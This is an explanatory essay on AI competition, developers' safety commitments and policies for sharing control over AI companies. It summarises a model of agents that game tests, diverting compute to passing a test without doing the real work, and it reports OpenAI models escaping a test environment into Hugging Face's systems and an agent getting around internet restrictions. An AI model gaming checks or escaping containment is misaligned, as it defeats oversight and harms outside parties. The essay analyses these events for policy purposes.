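Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, includes harm to outsiders in an economic model. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are his own. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that partly pursue the firm's profit and partly pursue something worthless to the firm's owner, such as passing a test without doing the real work. The agents divert some capacity to the worthless task.

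Prices limit how much AI agents divert from useful work. When agents divert more, firms have less AI doing useful work, so they want fewer workers to use alongside it and pay lower wages. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit at all a stronger reason to do it. This limits diversion without changing the agent's goals, and workers bear part of the cost through lower wages.

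Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, for example because agents break into other companies' systems. Firms ignore most of this expected loss because it falls on others. If one of 100 equal firms adds $100 million to the expected common loss, it bears only $1 million itself. As the loss becomes more likely, agents expect less from useful work but the same reward for passing the test, so they divert more and raise the risk further.

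In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. Under his formula, the chance of a common loss is roughly 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. He also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and only one possible outcome. Those answers are guesses, so they are weak evidence about the real economy.

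With fewer firms, each would bear more of the loss, so one of four equal firms would bear $25 million of that $100 million. But this might not reduce diversion. Pinter considers a similar case, in which a single AI controller directs the agents of many firms. Diversion can then rise or fall, because the controller takes more account of common losses but also considers how diversion lowers its firms' wage bill.

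Checking AI agents more closely doesn't always make people better off. When all firms do it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can help.

Pinter models firms that use AI rather than developers racing to build it, but the same distinction applies to developers. Customers lose money when a developer's agents fake their work, so they have a reason to switch to another developer. They have much less reason to switch when a developer's training runs endanger strangers.

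### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to commit not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptably low. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

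Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet. It does not commit to delaying in a close race against careless rivals. In the race model, a larger lead also allows more safety when everyone's capability is public. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2.

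This is direct evidence that a developer's leaders consider their rivals when deciding how much risk to accept, but weaker evidence that competition has made any model less safe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards, and that its old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards. Both writers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

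In its announcement, Anthropic blamed the change on competition, but also on inconclusive tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that a company probably can't meet alone. Critics were not persuaded, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

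Competitors can also copy one another's caution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

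### OpenAI pauses twice

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI then briefly slowed down twice without such help.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. In September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation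 of top AI models* (2026) reports. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI announced the August pause days after Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company in a winner-take-all race would be unlikely to stop while its closest rival continued, so the pauses are evidence against a race that extreme.

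But the pauses were short and partial. Smaller training runs continued in August, and Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon. OpenAI stopped only after its safeguards had failed. The pauses suggest that a visible failure can outweigh competitive pressure for a few weeks, but they are little evidence that a developer would give up a lead of several months to prevent an accident that hasn't happened yet.

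OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, OpenAI could do 100 units of monitored work with 120 units of computing power, while a rival that monitored nothing could do 120. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought market pressure would partly determine how long the effort lasted.

Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but declined to slow down alone in August. One would expect this from a company that fears losing ground. It would also make sense if Anthropic believed that its safeguards worked, as it said.

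### Could comparing developers settle the question?

Policies and pauses are only indirect evidence of how careful a developer is. Researchers could instead test how often each developer's AI agents cheat on tasks. In a hypothetical example, one developer's agents might cheat in 1 per cent of test runs and a competitor's in 50 per cent.

If two developers sold to the same customers but one's models were better aligned, competition would not have pushed them to the same standard. But researchers couldn't tell from that gap alone how much competition had affected either developer. Engineering skill, a model's age and the money spent on training it may all contribute to the gap. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to follow the same developers as their rivals came closer or fell behind.

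Customers also have good reason to punish cheating, because they pay for the work. A public ranking would help them see which agents cheat. But it would be a poor guide to the danger agents pose to outsiders, because a developer whose agents never cheated a customer could still have an accident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

### Can developers legally slow down together?

Developers that won't slow down alone might agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four kinds of pause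 that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreed | Developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities | Considerable, because courts may see a deal to restrict output |
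| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Required by law | A government orders the pause | None |

OpenAI paused voluntarily in August and September. Altman mentioned to his staff a pause with rivals, which could fall under the second row if it became a deal. The leading developers have signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Such government action could lead to the situation in the last row, where companies have the least to fear from competition law.

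Felstead expects courts to accept most other cooperation on safety, such as sharing reports of accidents or testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. But legal uncertainty may deter companies, since both the government and private parties can sue them. The two federal competition agencies also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

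A company can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a plan. Felstead also suggests that Congress extend an existing law on joint research to cover pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

In the race model, teams also often take more risks when they know their rivals' capabilities, so sharing a method for containing models is safer than sharing how close the next model is to release. Competition law makes a similar distinction, because companies can use release dates and prices to collude. In practice, safety information is hard to separate from information about capabilities, since a rival that tests an unreleased model for safety also learns how good it is.

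Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a pause agreed between AI developers. If four developers stopped expanding together and the price of AI rose by a tenth, they would profit from the delay whether or not it made anyone safer. A few executives would also have decided the pace of AI development for everyone else. An independent auditor could check that a model had failed a danger test, but only if the result was clear. Anthropic says some of its models have come close to its danger thresholds without clearly crossing them.

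## What could keep control over AI more widely shared?

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would pay people, but receiving money from an AI company doesn't by itself give them a say in what it does. Suppose a public fund owned shares in AI companies and paid every citizen $1,000 a year. Citizens would have no influence over the companies' next models unless the shares carried votes and citizens had some control over how the fund cast them.

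The US government's holdings in Intel and U.S. Steel show that a financial stake in a company can be separated from control over it. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, a chipmaker whose shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it holds a "golden share", which earns no dividends but lets it veto factory closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

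### Taxes on capital

Taxes address the first step in the argument by taking back some of the income that automation moves to owners. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax because full automation would make it easier to avoid a national one by moving capital elsewhere. A factory run by robots doesn't need skilled workers nearby, so its owner could build it almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters.

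Faster growth would also make it easier to move capital between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she needs most of a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other, compared with less than a year if it earns 100 per cent.

Past attempts to tax capital are not encouraging. According to the OECD, twelve of its member countries taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main rules. A global capital tax would need the consent of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, and of any country that might prefer to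 attract the capital.

Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, since an automated economy grows by accumulating capital. The tax could also worsen the third link, because a government funded by taxes on capital depends less on its citizens. In the earlier tax example, wage earners supplied 14 per cent of revenue after automation. Doubling the tax on capital income from 20 to 40 per cent would cut their share to 8 per cent.

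Governments could distribute ownership of capital instead of taxing the income from it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two approaches. Suppose capital earns 1,000 a year in an economy of ten people, and one woman owns all of it. If the government taxes this income at 90 per cent and divides the money equally among all ten, she ends up with 190 and the others with 90 each. They would have the same incomes if she owned 19 per cent of the shares and each of the others owned 9 per cent. But she keeps every vote under the tax, whereas shared ownership gives the other nine people 81 per cent of the votes, provided their shares carry voting rights.

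Growiec and colleagues add that an owner who keeps her capital has reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. They would also stop people from selling their shares, since sales could concentrate ownership again.

A single country could tax the use of AI, for instance by charging for each token. But Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become irrelevant in the long run, as income moves from AI software to chips and robots. A government could instead tax an AI monopolist's profits, but Jackson and Kanik find that these would at first be too small to compensate displaced workers, so it would also have to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it.

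### What public funds have done

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The money comes from the Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of mineral royalties. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce employment, though more people worked part-time.

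The dividend has been less secure than the fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022, to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In the next election voters chose Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore full payments, but the dividend was still only $1,000 in 2025.

Norway's much larger fund pays nothing directly to individuals. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year on public services. The fund owns roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and votes at shareholder meetings, but its rules bar it from holding more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the package with more than 75 per cent of the vote. Norway's fund is good evidence that a public fund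 can share wealth for decades, but it isn't designed to control companies.

### Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill intended to share both income and control more widely. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in their own stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could try to block decisions it thought harmful.

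In his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also wants the public to have equal representation on each company's board. Shares alone might not give the public much control. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares, for example, would carry only a quarter of the general vote.

The bill could give a president considerable influence over AI. The president would nominate all seven commissioners, although Congress would supply the list of candidates and the Senate would have to confirm them. Confirmation doesn't guarantee independence. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended.

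Public ownership would also give citizens a financial reason to oppose caution. If delaying a dangerous model cut the companies' value by a tenth, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each American.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump likes the general idea of public ownership. He said that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The scholars who proposed the tax behind the bill fear a worse version of public ownership, made through "corrupt backroom deals" between companies and the government (LPE Project,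 *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*).

In July 2026 Axios reported very preliminary discussions about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. The government would have owned part of a company whose products it was reviewing, which might be a reason to worry about such stakes. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move", and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that both companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI hoped other developers would contribute too, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

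### What AI companies propose

OpenAI warned in an April 2026 policy paper that the gains from AI could go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI", The Decoder reports. The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes a passage that says citizens would share in the fund's returns but doesn't mention votes.

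Sam Altman has suggested that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares. If companies issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after 10 years and half after 28. Altman's levy could eventually transfer as much ownership as Sanders's bill, though control would depend on whether the shares carried votes.

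OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls them marketing copy. Altman favours "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI instead of cash, while Musk wants the federal government to pay everyone a "universal high income", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Neither idea would give recipients a say in how companies train their models.

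Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would match the government's response to the level of unemployment. It proposes that at about 5 per cent unemployment, the government should expand existing investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, not direct stakes in AI companies. It reserves basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing for unprecedented unemployment. Amodei's essay of the same name suggests funding a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic also pledged $350 million for research and fellowships, which is about two days' revenue at its third-quarter rate.

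Unemployment is a poor trigger for measures against concentrated power, because owners' share of income can grow while everyone keeps a job. Anthropic partly recognises this and advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment.

### Limits on dominant companies

Competition measures act on the second link. Athey and Scott Morton's model implies that a regulator capping AI prices would have to cap usage and access fees together. Card payments may show why. In 2015 the European Union capped the fees that banks collect on card purchases. Britain's payments regulator later found that Visa and Mastercard had raised other fees by at least 25 per cent since 2017, although the cap may not have been the cause.

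A price cap on AI could also speed up job losses. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's high price slows the spread of AI, so workers who compete with AI lose less. A single legislature could impose a cap, but if the regulator set it too low, companies would invest less. Whoever set the price would also have power over every business that depended on AI.

Regulators can already block mergers. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after American regulators sued and European ones raised objections. But companies can get much of the benefit of a merger without a formal takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but allowed it. Merger control also doesn't stop a company from growing by building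 better models. And a government could use its power to approve mergers to favour friendly companies.

Making it easier to switch providers has worked in other markets. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free telephone numbers when they changed provider. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T cut its margins as the change approached. A similar rule could require AI companies to transfer an assistant's stored information to a competitor, which would remove one of the main reasons users may find it hard to leave. Legislators would have to impose the rule, companies would have to build common formats, and more companies would handle users' private information. Officials who designed the formats might also demand access to that information.

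A government could also pay for computers itself. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer using about 4,000 chips. That year, xAI had about 200,000 at its main site. Public computers can give researchers and small companies an alternative, but matching the leading AI companies would cost taxpayers billions of dollars, much of which would probably go to Nvidia. Legislators would have to approve the money, and officials would decide who could use the machines.

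### Workers on the board

In *Strike while AI is hot*, the British think tank IPPR proposes giving workers seats on company boards and new rights to bargain over AI. Since 1976, employees have filled half of the supervisory board at most German companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. At most German companies with between 500 and 2,000 workers, employees fill a third.

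In 1994 Germany dropped the one-third rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 workers but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies founded before and after the change and found that worker directors had no effect on wages or labour's share of income, and if anything increased investment. Shareholders may lose more when workers hold half of the seats than when they hold a third. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that companies where workers had half of the seats were worth 31 per cent less on the stock market than those where workers had a third.

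Workers have had more influence at Volkswagen, where building or moving a factory requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony also holds 20 per cent of the votes. In December 2024 the company dropped its threat of immediate factory closures in Germany, although the union accepted 35,000 job cuts by 2030.

But worker directors didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015. This is a discouraging precedent for alignment choices, which are also technical decisions that can harm outsiders while making money for a company and its staff. Workers would also lose their seats if AI replaced enough of them. Under the German thresholds, an AI company that shrank to 400 employees would generally owe them no seats, though a legislature could change the thresholds. This measure gives the state less power than most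 of the others do, because workers elect these directors.

### Trustees and citizens' assemblies

Trustees could represent people who don't work for an AI company. Anthropic's trust is the closest example, but its members choose their own successors. If politicians appointed them instead, the trustees would have a better claim to speak for the public, but the government would gain a way to influence the company's models. Founders or shareholders would have to agree to such a trust unless a law required it. The trustees would also need their own technical staff so that they didn't depend on management for information.

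A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems by choosing members at random. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens to recommend a voting system and promised to put their proposal to a referendum. The next year 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent. In France, President Macron promised to put forward the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter". He then rejected three of them, and the government weakened many others.

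An assembly's decisions would bind an AI company only if a law or the company's charter required it to accept them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise to accept the results when they asked the public about their models' behaviour. The French convention cost more than €5 million, which any leading developer could afford, but delay would be a bigger problem. British Columbia's assembly took most of a year, and a developer can release several models in that time. An assembly might therefore be better suited to writing parts of a behaviour specification than to approving each release. Whoever chose its questions and expert advisers would still have considerable influence, especially if the government chose them.

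### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can't challenge a decision they don't know about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees had revealed 41 per cent of the cases in health care and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often collect part of the money the government recovers, so the difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

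California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. A legislature could extend this protection to more employees and add rewards for reporting, at little cost apart from investigating false or trivial reports. However, whistleblowers can't decide what the company does. If they can report only to officials, the government learns what the company is doing, but the public may not. A company that automated its research would also have fewer employees who could notice a problem.

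### Bargaining over data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information, such as writers and researchers, bargain with AI companies through organisations they trust. These organisations would negotiate payment and limits on how companies use the data, which could share control as well as income. Competition authorities would have to confirm that a joint refusal to supply data isn't an illegal cartel.

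News publishers have tried something similar. In 2021 Australia passed a law that could force Google and Facebook to bargain with them. Facebook blocked news there for about a week, then signed deals after the government amended the law. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it wouldn't renew the deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on its platforms. The publishers got money only from companies that thought news was worth paying for, and they gained little say over how the platforms worked.

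Authors got a similar result from Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works and gave the authors no influence over Claude's values.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation or open models would be enough unless data producers can also bargain with AI companies, because those companies have political influence and the best closed models may stay ahead of open ones. But data producers may lose leverage as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on new human writing. Bargaining would also make data more expensive for small developers, and a government that chose which organisations could bargain would gain influence over the press and researchers.

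### The measures compared

| Measure | Link affected | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | First: income moves to owners | The 2021 minimum tax shows that many countries can agree | Capital can move abroad, and owners keep their votes |
| Public wealth fund | First | Alaska and Norway have shared oil wealth for decades | Citizens may get money but no control |
| Public shares with votes | First and fourth: owners choose AI's values | U.S. Steel's golden share gives the government a veto | The government gains power and may profit from risky releases |
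| Fee caps | Second: few firms collect the gains | Europe capped card fees | Companies can raise other fees, and cheaper AI may displace workers faster |
| Merger control | Second | Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm | It doesn't affect companies that grow without mergers |
| Easier switching | Second | AT&T cut its margins when customers could keep their numbers | Users may only exchange one owner for another |
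| Public computing | Second and fourth | Swiss institutions trained Apertus | Keeping up with the frontier is very expensive |
| Worker directors | Third: workers lose leverage | German companies kept investing, and Volkswagen's workers resisted factory closures | Workers may not protect outsiders, and automation can cost them their seats |
| Public trustees | Fourth | Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board | Trustees depend on management for information and on whoever appoints them |
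| Binding citizens' assembly | Third and fourth | British Columbia put its assembly's proposal to a referendum | It is slow, and the authorities can set the terms |
| Whistleblower protection | Third and fourth | Employees revealed more fraud in health care, where they could earn rewards | It provides information but no vote |
| Data bargaining | First, third and fourth | News publishers won payments in Australia and Canada | Companies can refuse to deal, and may come to need less new data |
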